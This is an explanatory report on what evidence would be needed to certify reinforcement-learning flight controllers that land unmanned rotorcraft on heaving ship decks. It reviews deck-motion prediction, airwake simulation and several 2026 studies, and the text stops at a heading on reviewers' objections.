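# Safety assurance for learned flight control in severe weather and on moving ship decks

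## What must be shown before a learned controller lands an aircraft on a ship

Many ships now carry unmanned rotorcraft, which need only a small deck because they take off and land vertically. Crews use them for search and rescue, surveillance, industrial inspection and tracking icebergs. Landing is the demanding part of the flight. The deck heaves (moves up and down), rolls (tilts from side to side) and pitches (tilts fore and aft), and the ship's superstructure breaks up the wind before it reaches the landing spot, creating a disturbance called the airwake. In *A Review on VTOL Autonomous Landing Strategies on Naval Dynamic Surfaces*, De Paula, Dwivedi and colleagues reviewed 56 publications on the problem and still consider safe landing in severe weather and high seas a challenge.

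The unmanned helicopters in naval service, such as the US Navy's Fire Scout, land using control laws that engineers wrote by hand. In 2026 two research groups tested learned controllers, which are trained rather than programmed, by flying aircraft onto moving test platforms. *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters* (Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports 411 landing trials on a motion rig and on a float in a wave pool. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (Shankar, Prachand and colleagues, 2026) reports 51 on a rig that replayed recorded ship heave. Neither group tested its controller on a ship at sea. Before a navy could trust a learned controller to land a working aircraft in wind and waves, somebody would have to show that it is safe enough, with evidence covering everything from the first approach to lashing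 the aircraft to the deck.

### One recovery from start to finish

An approach is one attempt to land. A recovery begins with the first approach and ends when the aircraft is secure on the ship or its operators give up, so it may include several approaches.

Binet and Kalra, in *Development and Evaluation of Helicopter Autopilot Modes for Ship-Deck Landing Maneuver*, programmed an automatic landing for a simulated full-size helicopter and frigate. The helicopter flies level towards the ship at 60 knots and 500 feet, descends along a 3° slope, slows to 20 knots, then levels off about 10 metres up at the ship's speed. A small unmanned aircraft would go through much the same stages. Over open water the aircraft mainly endangers itself, but near the stern a navigation error can make it hit the mast, the hangar or another aircraft.

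The next stage is a hover. De Paula and colleagues note that standard procedures for heavy helicopters always finish from a hover above the deck, and at least one team has tried holding station to one side first. The MQ-8C Fire Scout has a high hover at 30 feet and a low hover at 15 feet above its touchdown point. At this stage the rotor is turning in the airwake, close to the ship's structure, and if it hits, debris could reach anyone on deck or in an open hangar.

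The aircraft may then have to wait, because the deck alternates between rough and quiet spells and it is sensible to hover until a quiet one. Navy pilots do not watch the deck while hovering because its movement disorients them. According to Texas A&M University, they learn to watch a gyro-stabilised bar of green light that gives them an artificial horizon. Automatic systems use other cues, and the landing strategy in *Autonomous Ship Deck Landing Strategies for Unmanned Rotorcraft* (2025) relies on a forecast of the deck's motion. Waiting does not itself injure anyone, but it uses fuel or battery power in rough air.

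How hard an aircraft lands on a moving deck depends partly on when it arrives. Shankar and colleagues used a measured record of ship heave to consider an aircraft descending at a steady 0.5 metres per second. It would hit the deck faster than that at half of all possible arrival times, because the deck rises as often as it falls. The deck's tilt at touchdown also matters, and De Paula and colleagues list rollover, sliding and overloaded landing gear as results of large deck angles. Rollover is about the worst of these for people nearby, because the rotor is still turning.

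Cutting the thrust is difficult on a heaving deck because an ordinary drone autopilot shuts its motors down once the airframe stops moving, which never happens there. The aircraft would remain under power, free to slide or tip. Shankar and colleagues therefore had their controller cut the thrust 7 centimetres above the deck, so that the drone lands with enough weight on its legs to stay in place. The drawback is a short unpowered fall with no control over the speed of contact.

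Finally, the crew secures the aircraft, usually by lashing it down, and moves it to the hangar. The Civil Aviation Authority points out that deck motion affects a helicopter's safety for as long as it stays on deck. Example limits reproduced by de Paula and colleagues reflect this. By day, a wheeled helicopter may land with up to 4° of roll if the deck has no securing system, and up to 6° if it has one. People also walk up to the aircraft at this stage. A drone carries nobody, so the risk to people during a recovery falls almost entirely on the ship's crew, and much of it comes after a landing that a researcher would already have counted as a success.

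### How a learned controller differs from a programmed one

Binet and Kalra describe a good example of a programmed landing decision. Their system starts the final descent only when four conditions hold at once. The last two peaks in deck height must differ by less than 0.6 metres, the last two heave periods must differ by less than 0.6 seconds, and the helicopter must be within half a metre of its spot both lengthwise and sideways. The system then adds one heave period to the current time, subtracts 4.75 seconds, and begins the descent at the resulting time, aiming to touch down when the deck is at its highest. An inspector can take the requirement "do not descend while the heave is still changing", find the lines that implement it, and test them, even though all of these numbers are open to argument and Binet and Kalra say that the thresholds may need to be reconsidered for high seas.

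A learned controller, or policy, has no such lines. It is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into flight commands using a large set of numbers called weights. The layer sizes that Shankar and colleagues report imply roughly 96,000 weights. Training sets these values, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score.

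During training, the network reads sensor values in a simulator and issues a command. The simulator then calculates where the aircraft and the deck move next, and a formula written by the engineers turns the result into a number called the reward. Angelis and colleagues, for instance, rewarded the network for getting closer to the pad, keeping it in the camera's view and matching its speed and tilt at close range. They deducted reward for jerky commands, and added a bonus for landing and a penalty for failing. An optimisation program then adjusts the network's weights to make commands that led to higher total rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats. Shankar and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated aircraft in parallel, and the first stage of training took about three hours on a desktop computer.

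What the training maximises is an average over many simulated flights of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Shankar and colleagues used γ = 0.99 at 20 decisions a second, so a touchdown bonus five seconds away carries about 37% of its face value.

In training, breaking a requirement such as "never touch down faster than 0.5 metres per second" only lowers the controller's score. The average score can be excellent even if the controller still lands badly in some rare combination of wave and gust, which the simulator may never have produced. An inspector also has no list of requirements to trace line by line into the code. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, describes neural-network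 policies as difficult to verify formally and calls for new ways of certifying systems that contain them. Until such methods exist, most of the evidence has to come from watching what the controller does. The advantage of a learned controller is that engineers no longer have to hand-code every manoeuvre, as Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) note in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, for which they trained a policy to land a simulated rocket.

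The policy seldom flies the whole aircraft. In the common arrangement it issues fairly high-level commands and a conventional autopilot carries them out:

- **Velocity commands.** The policy of Shankar and colleagues outputs a speed along each of three axes and a turn rate. Fixed caps apply, among them 0.8 metres per second for descent. An autopilot running standard ArduCopter software works out what the motors must do.
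- **Attitude and thrust commands.** The policy of Angelis and colleagues outputs roll, pitch, yaw and total thrust, which leaves the autopilot with less to decide. A conventional PX4 controller tracks them.

The split helps the case for safety. Engineers can test the autopilot by familiar methods, the caps hold whatever the network does, and a runtime safety filter, a separate check that overrides the policy when a safety margin runs out, has a natural place in the design. The split does not prevent poor decisions by the policy, because the autopilot will accurately carry out even a badly timed descent.

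### Hazards, safety cases and operating limits

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a hazard as an item, event, activity or situation that could cause injury or damage equipment or the environment. A drone hovering two metres from a hangar door is a hazard even if nothing happens. The standard defines an accident as an event in which someone is killed or injured, so the sinking of an empty drone beside the ship does not count if nobody is hurt. It also excludes the loss of property from "risk to life" unless people are harmed. A navy that also wants to avoid losing aircraft must extend the safety argument to cover those losses.

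The standard describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim might be that a certain drone can land on a certain class of patrol ship, in stated winds and deck motion, without unacceptable danger to the crew. The argument covers each hazard and the reasons it is under control. The evidence supports the argument and can include flight trials, simulations and analysis. The Ministry of Defence uses the term "counter-evidence" for results that count against the safety case, which can include a single hard landing in a trial.

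A claim that a learned controller can land safely on a ship must state the conditions it covers, and ship aviation already has a way to state them. *Enabling rotary wing maritime aviation for HMS Queen Elizabeth* (Dyer, Walsh and McQuaid, 2020) defines a ship-helicopter operating limit as a range of wind speeds and directions over the deck, together with maximum pitch and roll, for one aircraft type at one landing spot. Each limit holds only for a particular range of aircraft weights, a particular approach path and particular visibility, so the same helicopter has different limits by day and by night. Setting these limits takes a lot of flying. On HMS Queen Elizabeth, a Royal Navy aircraft carrier, the trials team made 987 landings in a little over two weeks, in seas up to sea state 5, using two helicopter types with test pilots on board. The team used analysis to extend the results to other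 helicopter types.

### Crash, timeout, abort and non-recovery

Studies of automatic landing report their bad outcomes under several names, and the differences decide what a success rate is worth.

A crash is contact with the deck, the ship or the sea outside stated limits. The limits vary, so a crash rate means little without them. Angelis and colleagues count a training attempt as a failure if the contact force exceeds 10 newtons or the drone strays more than 10 metres from the platform, even though straying involves no contact. They do not count a gentle touch that misses the landing criteria as a failure, and the drone may try again.

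A timeout is an approach that reaches its time limit without landing or crashing. Chowdhury and Joshi count timeouts separately from crashes, reporting 3,237 crashes and 107 timeouts in 100,000 simulated rocket flights.

An abort is a deliberate decision to break off the descent. The aircraft then makes another approach (a retry) or diverts elsewhere. Aborts are normal in ship aviation, and the US Navy information sheet *Flight Deck and Operations* describes wave-off lights used to order the pilot to abort. Shankar and colleagues recorded an abort as a retry, not a failure. This seems right, since having to complete every approach would be more dangerous than sometimes needing a second one.

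A non-recovery occurs when the recovery ends without a landing or a crash because there is no time, no energy or no permitted approach left for another attempt.

If a landing attempt times out near the coast, a drone with enough fuel can go round again or fly to an airfield. Several hundred miles out, there may be no airfield in range and no second ship, and each failed approach uses up some of the drone's only reserve, its fuel. On the night of 30 March 2012, an MQ-8B Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS Simpson off West Africa could not lock on to the recovery system it needed for a deck landing. Operators made several approaches and tried to find the fault. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* records that they then positioned the aircraft a safe distance from the ship and ended the flight in the sea. sUAS News (2012) quotes a Navy statement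 that the aircraft had reached its minimum fuel limits. The crew later recovered it from the water relatively intact. Nobody was hurt and nothing struck the ship, so a count of deck crashes would not include this mishap.

The Simpson case also shows that failed approaches are not always independent. The fault on the Fire Scout persisted between approaches, so each new attempt met the same obstacle. Weather has a similar effect, because a sea that is too rough for the first approach is usually still too rough ten minutes later. If one approach in ten fails, the chance of three failing in a row is one in a thousand only if the failures are independent. Anyone who relies on retries therefore has to show that the second attempt has a real chance of succeeding when the first has failed.

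### Three questions for every result

Shankar and colleagues carried out their 51 landings on a deck rig that moved only up and down, over 70 centimetres, and had no airwake. Dyer and colleagues define operating limits by wind, pitch and roll, so the landings are useful but don't establish any part of those limits.

The studies defined a failed landing differently. Shankar and colleagues required a vertical speed of at most 0.5 metres per second relative to the deck when thrust was cut. Angelis and colleagues accepted a relative speed of up to 1.5 metres per second. A landing at 1 metre per second fails the first test but can pass the second, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. Chowdhury and Joshi set no limit on tilt at touchdown.

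The strength of a reported crash rate depends on how many independent trials support it. Fifty-one landings without a crash cannot rule out a true crash rate of a few per cent. A larger count helps only to the extent that the trials are independent. The 100,000 rocket flights all took place in one simulator, so an error in its wind model would affect every flight. Its makers also say they did not calibrate its weather ranges against flight data. The 51 drone landings also share one aircraft, one deck rig and one heave record.

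## How deck motion is bounded and predicted: an unmanned helicopter and a Dutch patrol ship

In *Autonomous Ship Deck Landing Strategies for Unmanned Rotorcraft*, Mark Voskuijl and colleagues from the Netherlands Defence Academy and the Royal Netherlands Navy simulated a 100 kg unmanned helicopter landing on an ocean-going patrol vessel over a wide range of sea states, ship speeds and headings. These conditions strongly affected the helicopter's touchdown speed and how close it came to its landing spot.

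Sea state is a scale from 0 to 9 for the roughness of the sea, based on significant wave height, which is the average height of the highest third of the waves. Sea state 4 covers 1.25 to 2.5 metres, sea state 5 goes up to 4 metres and sea state 6 up to 6 metres. The same waves move a small ship more than a large one, and a ship rolls far more when waves hit its side than when it heads into them. A claim to land "in sea state 5" is therefore incomplete without the ship, its speed and its heading.

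### How navies set operating limits

Navies test each type of aircraft on each class of ship. *Helicopter/Ship Qualification Testing* (Carico, Fang and colleagues, 2003), a NATO handbook, explains that limits found on land do not apply at sea, because a ship combines a confined landing area with turbulence, deck motion and poor visual cues. Manufacturers sometimes publish general limits for ships, but they cannot test every pairing, so they leave large margins. A navy that wants to fly in worse weather than those limits allow has to run its own trials.

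In March 2023 a German team tested the NH90 Sea Lion helicopter on the support ship Bonn. According to the Bundeswehr's *Pushing the limits as a team*, the team made more than 300 landings in about 30 flying hours, 73 of them at night. They loaded the helicopter with crash test dummies and 1.2 tons of lead to bring it to its full operating weight. Under the older procedure, the crew would have approached each limit in small steps and repeated the tests as the wind changed.

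The Germans instead borrowed a method from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the Dutch navy. *Successful airflow measurements on a ship model* (DNW, 2022) describes its four steps. Engineers measure the airflow around a model of the ship in a wind tunnel, then fly the helicopter on land in various winds. They combine the two sets of data to predict an envelope of safe conditions, then test that envelope at sea. A captain can use the approved envelope to check which winds and deck motions permit a landing, and to choose a course and speed that bring the deck inside the limits. However, the Bonn's test pilots point out that a ship sailing with other ships may not be free to turn.

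The pilot's judgment is one of the measurements in these trials. On the Bonn, a limit could come from engine power, the range of the controls or the pilot's rating of the workload. The team set the workload limit at the level where a pilot with standard training can still complete the landing. The ratings give early warning because a pilot can report that a landing went well but left almost no margin.

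An easy landing and a near failure can look the same from the deck, so without a pilot to ask, the test team has to measure the difference. *Control Design Framework for Automated Landing of a VTOL Drone*, by Pollack, Pfeifle and colleagues, lists possible measures, including how hard the actuators work, how often they reach their limits and how well the aircraft resists gusts. The target values for crewed helicopters need rescaling for small drones. Some existing limits also depend on what a pilot can see. Dutch and British pilots may land at night if they come alongside facing forward, but they land facing into the wind only by day, because they have a poor view of the deck when facing that way. A drone's limits would depend on its sensors. *Optimal Approaches of Unmanned Helicopters in Wind-Sensitive Maritime Operations* (2025) notes that drones still lack the standard procedures and established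 limits that crewed helicopters have.

Standard training gives a navy some reason to expect the next pilot to cope roughly as well as the last. But retraining a learned controller changes its weights, which may change how it behaves near the edge of the envelope, so someone would also have to show that the old limits still hold.

### Why heave is harder to wait out than tilt

*Intelligent Vision-based Autonomous Ship Landing of VTOL UAVs* (2022) gives landing limits of 8° of roll and 3° of pitch in either direction for the US Navy's Oliver Hazard Perry frigates. A ship of similar size rolls with a period of 10.1 seconds and pitches with a period of 6.5 seconds, so its roll passes through level about every five seconds. An aircraft can therefore measure the tilt, hover while it is too large and land when it eases, although the tilt can still change during the last second or two of the descent.

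With heave, the damage depends on the contact speed, which is the aircraft's descent speed plus the deck's upward speed. The aircraft has to commit to landing before contact. An aircraft descending at 0.5 metres per second makes contact at 0.9 metres per second if the deck is rising at 0.4, and at 0.1 if the deck is falling at 0.4. The landing at 0.9 metres per second has more than three times the impact energy of the same descent onto a still deck, and it would fail the limit that Shankar and colleagues set.

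A deck can move at 0.4 metres per second even without a storm. If it heaves half a metre above and below its average height every eight seconds, it reaches a speed of 2π × 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.39 metres per second. An aircraft descending from 2 metres up at 0.5 metres per second takes roughly four seconds to land, which is half a heave cycle, so a deck that was falling when the descent began will be rising when the aircraft arrives.

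Pitch adds to the vertical motion because the landing spot is usually near the stern. If the spot is 40 metres behind the point the ship pitches around, 1° of pitch moves it by 0.7 metres. At a period of 6.5 seconds, its vertical speed peaks at nearly 0.7 metres per second, even though the pitch is well inside the frigate's 3° limit. Limits on tilt therefore do not guarantee a gentle landing. The Civil Aviation Authority found that civil helicopter operators set their deck limits in roll and pitch. The operators also considered the heave rate important but left the pilot to judge it by eye, so a drone needs another way to assess it.

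One answer is to move up and down with the deck. Härkegård (2025), in *Automatically Landing a Helicopter on a Moving Ship*, describes how the Skeldar V-200, an unmanned naval helicopter, does this. The helicopter follows the ship's average forward motion and ignores its momentary roll and pitch. When the remote pilot presses a button to land, it starts to match the heave. The ship sends the deck's vertical speed over a data link, but a helicopter that simply copied this speed would always lag behind. The control system therefore also estimates the deck's acceleration. It treats the heave, over a short time, as a sine wave:

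v = A sin(ωt + φ)

Here v is the deck's vertical speed, A its peak value, ω the frequency and φ the phase. In a sine wave the acceleration changes at a rate of −ω²v, so the system can update its estimate from the measured speed. Härkegård reports successful flights over a large motion platform but gives no touchdown speeds.

### Two landing strategies for the Dutch helicopter

The standard strategy in the Dutch study also follows the deck. Pollack and colleagues, who include Voskuijl, give its rule for vertical speed:

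commanded speed = deck's vertical speed − (height above deck ÷ τ)

The constant τ is a time in seconds. If it is 4, the helicopter closes on the deck at 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres above it, and at 0.25 metres per second when it is 1 metre above it. In principle this gives a soft landing, but the helicopter has to bob with the ship throughout the descent, and any lag in following the deck adds to the error at contact.

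The new strategy uses a sensor on the deck to forecast a fairly long spell in which the deck will sink at a steady rate, then flies the aircraft directly there, aiming to touch down in the middle of that spell. Binet and Kalra's system instead aims for the top of the heave. The eight-second heave described above shows why the middle of the fall may be a better target for an aircraft descending at 0.5 metres per second. If the aircraft aims for the top, where the deck is momentarily still, and arrives a second early, it makes contact at 0.78 metres per second. Touching down in the middle of the fall reduces the contact speed to 0.11 metres per second, or 0.22 if the aircraft is a second early or late.

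The forecast reduced both the average and the peak touchdown speed. In the worst conditions that Voskuijl and colleagues simulated, it cut the landing impact by as much as 60%. Hennecken's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Autonomous UAV Landing on Stochastic Maritime Targets* (2025), describes this as a cut in touchdown speed and adds that landing accuracy improved by 53%. A 60% cut in speed would remove 84% of the impact energy. That is a large gain where it is most needed, but a percentage does not show whether the landing gear could take the remaining impact. Conventional control laws flew the helicopter both with and without the forecast, so the improvement came from better timing, not from machine learning.

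The strategy also depends on the quality of the sensor and the forecast, which simulation can only partly test. Pollack and colleagues described a follow-on project, still in its design phase, to try motion forecasts at sea with a 10 kg winged drone and a larger Dutch naval ship.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Waves tend to arrive in groups, and the smaller waves between groups give a ship calm spells, or quiescent periods. *Quiescent Periods for Helicopter Landing on Ships* (2017), from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, describes how a landing officer uses them. A minute or two before the landing, the officer judges from the recent motion and the look of the sea whether calm spells are likely, and calls the helicopter in. While it hovers beside the ship, the officer counts the waves in each group and estimates whether the deck will settle after the next two or three.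 If so, the helicopter moves over the deck for a 10-to-30-second window and lands at the first suitable crest.

Software can try to do the same from the deck's recent motion. In simulations by Abujoub, a drone measured the deck with a laser sensor, forecast its movement and looked for chances to land. The tests used 105 sets of ship motion covering sea states 2 to 6, every heading from 0° to 180°, and speeds of 6 to 10 knots. According to Hennecken, forecasting reduced the number of landing attempts by about two per trial case. These forecasts assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (2026) points out that their accuracy depends on how well the assumed pattern matches the irregular motion of a real ship.

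Predicting deck motion further ahead requires measuring the waves before they reach the ship. *VTOL UAS Auto-recovery Using a Tested Long-Term Motion Prediction Method* (Ferrier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes a radar that maps the sea out to about 2 kilometres. One model calculates how those waves will travel, and another how the ship will respond. In deep water, wave energy travels at gT/4π, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the wave period. For ten-second waves this is about 7.8 metres per second, so a group of waves 2 kilometres away takes a little over four minutes to reach a stationary ship. The system is intended to extend operations to about sea state 6. The radar data proved reliable in a trial, but measuring the waves is only the first step in predicting deck motion.

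*Robust Helicopter Ship Deck Landing With Guaranteed Timing* (2026) presents a method that mathematically guarantees a time window for touchdown. The target position and the time available come from a forecast of the ship's motion, and the paper leaves errors in that forecast to future work. If the forecast is poor, even a precise controller could bring the helicopter to the deck exactly on time but while the deck is rising.

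Researchers also need realistic deck motion on which to compare their methods. Schwartz's *Systematic Characterization of the Naval Environment (SCONE)* describes a public library of motion records for surface warships and aircraft carriers, chosen for conditions that make recovery difficult. The records let different teams test against the same motion, but they come from a computer simulation of generic hulls, so a good result on them does not establish that a method will work on a real ship.

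### Learning when to land

*WaveLander* (Li, Sit and colleagues, July 2026) trains a neural network to time a drone's landing without explicitly forecasting the deck's motion. The network receives the drone's height above the deck, its vertical speed relative to the deck, the deck's tilt, and how fast the tilt is changing. It also keeps a short-term memory of earlier readings. Its only output is a vertical speed of up to 0.45 metres per second, up or down, and a conventional controller does the rest of the flying.

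During training, the reward for descending is multiplied by

α = 1 − 2g(1 − s)

where g is close to 1 near the deck and shrinks with height, while s is 1 over a fairly level deck and drops towards 0 once the tilt passes about 4.6°. Over a level deck α is 1, so descending always earns reward. Over a badly tilted deck, the published settings make α negative below about 0.76 metres, and the drone then earns reward for climbing. Nobody programmed a rule for switching between descending, holding and retreating, but the trained network does all three.

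The team compared WaveLander with a method that lined the drone up and then descended at a constant 0.3 metres per second. They ran 100 simulated landings per case on two drone models, CF2 and X2, with the same random deck motions for both methods. A landing counted as a success if the tilt mismatch at touchdown was at most 0.10 radians (5.7°).

| Maximum roll and pitch | CF2, constant descent | CF2, WaveLander | X2, constant descent | X2, WaveLander |
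|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 33% | 66% | 27% | 76% |
| 40° | 14% | 60% | 21% | 54% |
| 60° | 8% | 39% | 5% | 30% |

The gains are too large to be luck. But the constant descent does not respond to the deck's motion, so it is easy to beat, and a simple programmed rule such as "wait until the tilt is small" might have achieved much of the same gain. The success test also does not include contact speed, so a hard landing on a level deck counts as a success. On the other hand, these decks tilt far beyond a frigate's limits, so the failure rates would not apply to a frigate. One outdoor test, in waves of 0.8 to 0.9 metres and wind gusting to 18 knots, showed that the system could run on a real drone, but one test cannot give a success rate.

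In October 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues at Shanghai University added a forecast to this design in *Prediction-Informed Landing Window Planning for UAV Landing on USV*. They trained a separate network on the recorded motion of a small unmanned boat in high seas. It uses the last two seconds of roll and pitch to predict the next second in ten steps. The landing policy receives these ten values along with WaveLander's four inputs and commands a vertical speed of up to 0.8 metres per second.

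The typical (root-mean-square) forecast error was 0.91 for pitch and 1.00 for roll, presumably in degrees, although the paper gives no unit. In one simulated run, the policy switched from descending to climbing at four seconds, and the deck began to tilt sharply at about five. The paper gives no success rate and no comparison with the same policy flying without the forecast, so it does not show that the forecast makes landings safer. One second of warning is also short. In that time, an aircraft at full descent speed covers the last 0.8 metres, and a frigate that rolls every ten seconds completes a tenth of a cycle.

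The larger gap is heave, which the group leaves to future work. The group had limited data from high seas and used only roll and pitch in the forecast and the planning. The planner can therefore pick a moment when the deck will be level without any forecast of whether it will be rising. If the deck were rising at 0.4 metres per second at that moment, an aircraft descending at the policy's top speed would hit it at 1.2 metres per second.

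Like these two groups, Hennecken used learning only for the vertical motion and conventional software for the horizontal control. The learned controller was trained over a simulated deck with irregular heave. In simulations of a palm-sized drone, this hybrid landed successfully 86.6% of the time and took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 11.5 seconds for a fully conventional controller. Its success rate did not drop in high seas, reaching 89% in sea state 7. In strong winds that were not included in its training, its performance collapsed, while the conventional controller remained stable.

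## How ship wind is modelled as a hazard: a learned correction for a helicopter waiting beside a ship

Hennecken's controller was not trained in strong wind, which is especially hard to simulate near a ship because it changes within a few metres of the superstructure. Simulators usually use a simpler wind model instead. *A Residual PPO Method for Shipboard Helicopter Landing Control* (Chang and Ai, 2026) tests a small learned correction to a conventional controller in simplified wind. The simulated helicopter had to hold its position relative to a moving ship while waiting to land. The journal *Aerospace* published the reviewers' reports with the article, and several of the objections concern the simulated wind and deck motion.

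### What the airwake does to an aircraft

A ship's mast, funnel, bridge and hangar are blunt shapes with sharp edges. Wind cannot follow their corners, so it breaks away and rolls up into eddies that drift across the flight deck. The number of eddies per second is roughly

f = St × v ÷ l

where v is the wind speed, l is the width of the obstacle and St is the Strouhal number, about 0.2 for many blunt shapes. A wind of 20 metres per second past a 15-metre-wide hangar would shed an eddy about every four seconds. Smaller ships shed smaller eddies at higher frequencies, and Scott, Kelly and colleagues, in *Using Piloted Simulation to Measure Pilot Workload of Landing a Helicopter*, note that these add less to a pilot's workload. A small drone may not benefit in the same way, because an eddy that averages out over a 16-metre rotor can engulf a one-metre aircraft.

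Most of the airwake's energy lies between 0.2 and 2 cycles per second (Taymourtash, Zanotti and colleagues, 2022, *Unsteady Load Assessment of a Scaled-Helicopter Model in a Ship Airwake*). Pilots can correct disturbances up to about 1.6 cycles per second. Slow gusts are easy to counter, and very fast ones average out before they move the aircraft far. The airwake's gusts fall in between, where the pilot has to work hardest.

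The air behind the hangar can also reduce lift. Taymourtash and colleagues describe a Canadian experiment in which a frigate's airwake cut the thrust of a model rotor by up to 15%. A hovering helicopter that suddenly lost that much thrust would sink about 0.7 metres in the first second if nothing corrected it. Researchers at the University of Liverpool also found a loss of thrust in a headwind and, with the wind 45° off the bow, a "pressure wall" that the helicopter has to push through as it moves across the deck. In their own wind tunnel tests, Taymourtash and colleagues moved a powered rotor towards a model frigate. The fluctuating loads grew as the rotor neared the landing spot, and grew much faster when the wind came from 30° or 60° to port than when it came from ahead.

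Close to the deck, a rotor gains lift from ground effect, because the surface slows the air it pushes down. Chang and Ai used the Cheeseman–Bennett formula for this:

thrust near the deck ÷ thrust in open air = 1 ÷ (1 − (R/4z)²)

Here R is the rotor's radius and z its height above the deck. A rotor of 8 metres radius gains about 7% in thrust when it is 8 metres above the deck. If the deck rises 2 metres, the gain increases to 12.5%, and it falls again as the deck drops. The effect also appears suddenly when the helicopter moves sideways from above the sea to above the deck. Wind tunnel measurements in *Subscale Wind Tunnel Experiments on the Aerodynamics of a Rotor* (2026) show that ground effect, the airwake and air recirculating off the hangar all change together during an approach.

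### Three ways to simulate ship wind

The standard turbulence models for fixed-wing aircraft, Dryden and von Kármán, pass random noise through a filter to give gusts a realistic strength at each frequency. In the Dryden model, the energy of fore-and-aft gusts at frequency ω is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + (Lω/V)²)

where V is the airspeed and L sets the size of a typical gust. The von Kármán model fits measured turbulence better but needs a more complicated filter. Both describe open air, so they leave out the ship. A controller trained only on this kind of turbulence would never meet the loss of lift behind a hangar. *Modeling and Simulation of UAV Carrier Landings* (2019) uses a standard carrier model that deals with this by adding a table of the steady airwake and a random part that depends on the aircraft's position.

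Another option is to compute the airflow around the ship in advance and store it. Scott and colleagues computed 30 seconds of flow around a 150-metre frigate in a 40-knot wind, with a separate calculation for each wind angle. They stored the result on a one-metre grid, rescaled it for other wind speeds and ship sizes, and replayed it in a loop. This puts the dangerous air in the right places, but it has several gaps:

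- The rotor feels the airwake but does not disturb it, although on a real ship each changes the other.
- The airwake simply moves with the ship, so the deck's motion does not create any new turbulence.
- Thirty seconds is too short to include rare gusts, and a learned controller could adapt to those particular 30 seconds after meeting them thousands of times.
- The grid cannot represent eddies smaller than a metre, which matter more to a small drone.

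It is also unclear how accurate a stored airwake needs to be. Dadswell, Fernandez and colleagues, in *A Digital Approach to Ship-Helicopter Operations Clearance*, found no standard, so they had test pilots land in a simulator while they strengthened or weakened the airwake. From the pilots' ratings, they proposed tolerances of 20% for mean wind speed and 10% for turbulence intensity. They then compared a computed airwake for the Royal Navy's Type 23 frigate with measurements on a model in a water tunnel. The mean wind was within tolerance, but the turbulence was not always. A drone may need different tolerances, since the proposed ones depend on what a pilot notices.

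The option that needs the least computation is control-equivalent turbulence input (CETI), which replaces the wind with extra control inputs. Engineers record a helicopter flying in turbulence and calculate which control inputs would have produced the same motion in still air. They subtract the pilot's actual inputs and use the remainder to represent the turbulence. In the simulator, they add filtered noise to the controls to produce similar disturbances.

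CETI is fast enough for the huge number of flights that reinforcement learning needs. But its basic form does not represent how the airwake varies with position, so the aircraft never crosses from clean air into the hangar's wake. Its four control inputs also cannot reproduce every combination of forces and rotations that a gust can cause. Each model applies to one type of aircraft, and *Identification of Control-Equivalent Turbulence Input (CETI) Models from Rotorcraft Simulations* (2025) derives separate models for a utility helicopter and three kinds of small drone. Dadswell and colleagues used an enhanced version that looks up the mean wind and turbulence strength at the aircraft's position, which captures some of the airwake's variation.

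### A learned correction with limited authority

Chang and Ai used CETI for the wind. Their conventional controller has an outer loop, which decides how the helicopter should move, and an inner loop, which carries out those commands. The outer loop uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion. In simplified form:

new command = current command + (wanted acceleration − measured acceleration) ÷ G

G is the acceleration that one unit of command produces. A gust changes the measured acceleration, so the controller can respond without a model of the wind. Delays and errors in G leave some of the disturbance uncorrected, and the learned correction is meant to reduce what remains.

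The learned part is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It adds a correction, or residual, to the outer loop's commands:

total command = conventional command + k × (network output, clipped to between −1 and 1)

The constant k is a fixed scale for each command channel that limits the network to about 20–30% of the authority. If a channel allowed tilt commands of up to 10°, for example, the network could add or subtract 2° to 3°. The conventional controller is complete without the network, so engineers can fall back on it by setting the correction to zero. The limit is much looser in *Design of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Speed Compensator for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025), where the network can move the rotor speed anywhere within its permitted range.

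A small correction can still cause trouble close to a ship. A steady 2° tilt in the wrong direction accelerates a hovering helicopter sideways at about 0.34 metres per second squared, which moves it 1.5 metres in three seconds. The conventional controller would oppose this motion, but someone has to show that it would do so in time. Chang and Ai limited how far and how fast the controls can move, and described a basic emergency go-around. They left a formal proof of stability and a detailed design for backup control to future work.

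They tested the waiting phase with randomised (Monte Carlo) simulations and with the wind over the deck at 0°, 45° and 90°. Across the three directions, the results were:

| Measure | Range |
|---|---|
| Within the tighter "Desired" limits | 84.8–86.0% |
| Within the looser "Adequate" limits | 95.6–96.6% |
| Success rate | 96.2–97.0% |
| Typical (root-mean-square) position error | 0.246–0.263 m |

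The Desired and Adequate figures are presumably shares of time rather than of flights, since one reviewer calls them "occupancy". The correction improved on both the conventional controller and a network flying without one, but the helicopter still failed to hold position in 3–4% of cases. Chang and Ai did not systematically classify these failures, so they could be harmless drifts or near-collisions. We cannot tell which from the average error, because clearance from the hangar depends on the largest error.

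The results barely change with wind direction, which is surprising because a real airwake changes a lot with it. The controller may be robust, or the simplified wind may not differ enough between the three directions to challenge it.

### The reviewers' objections

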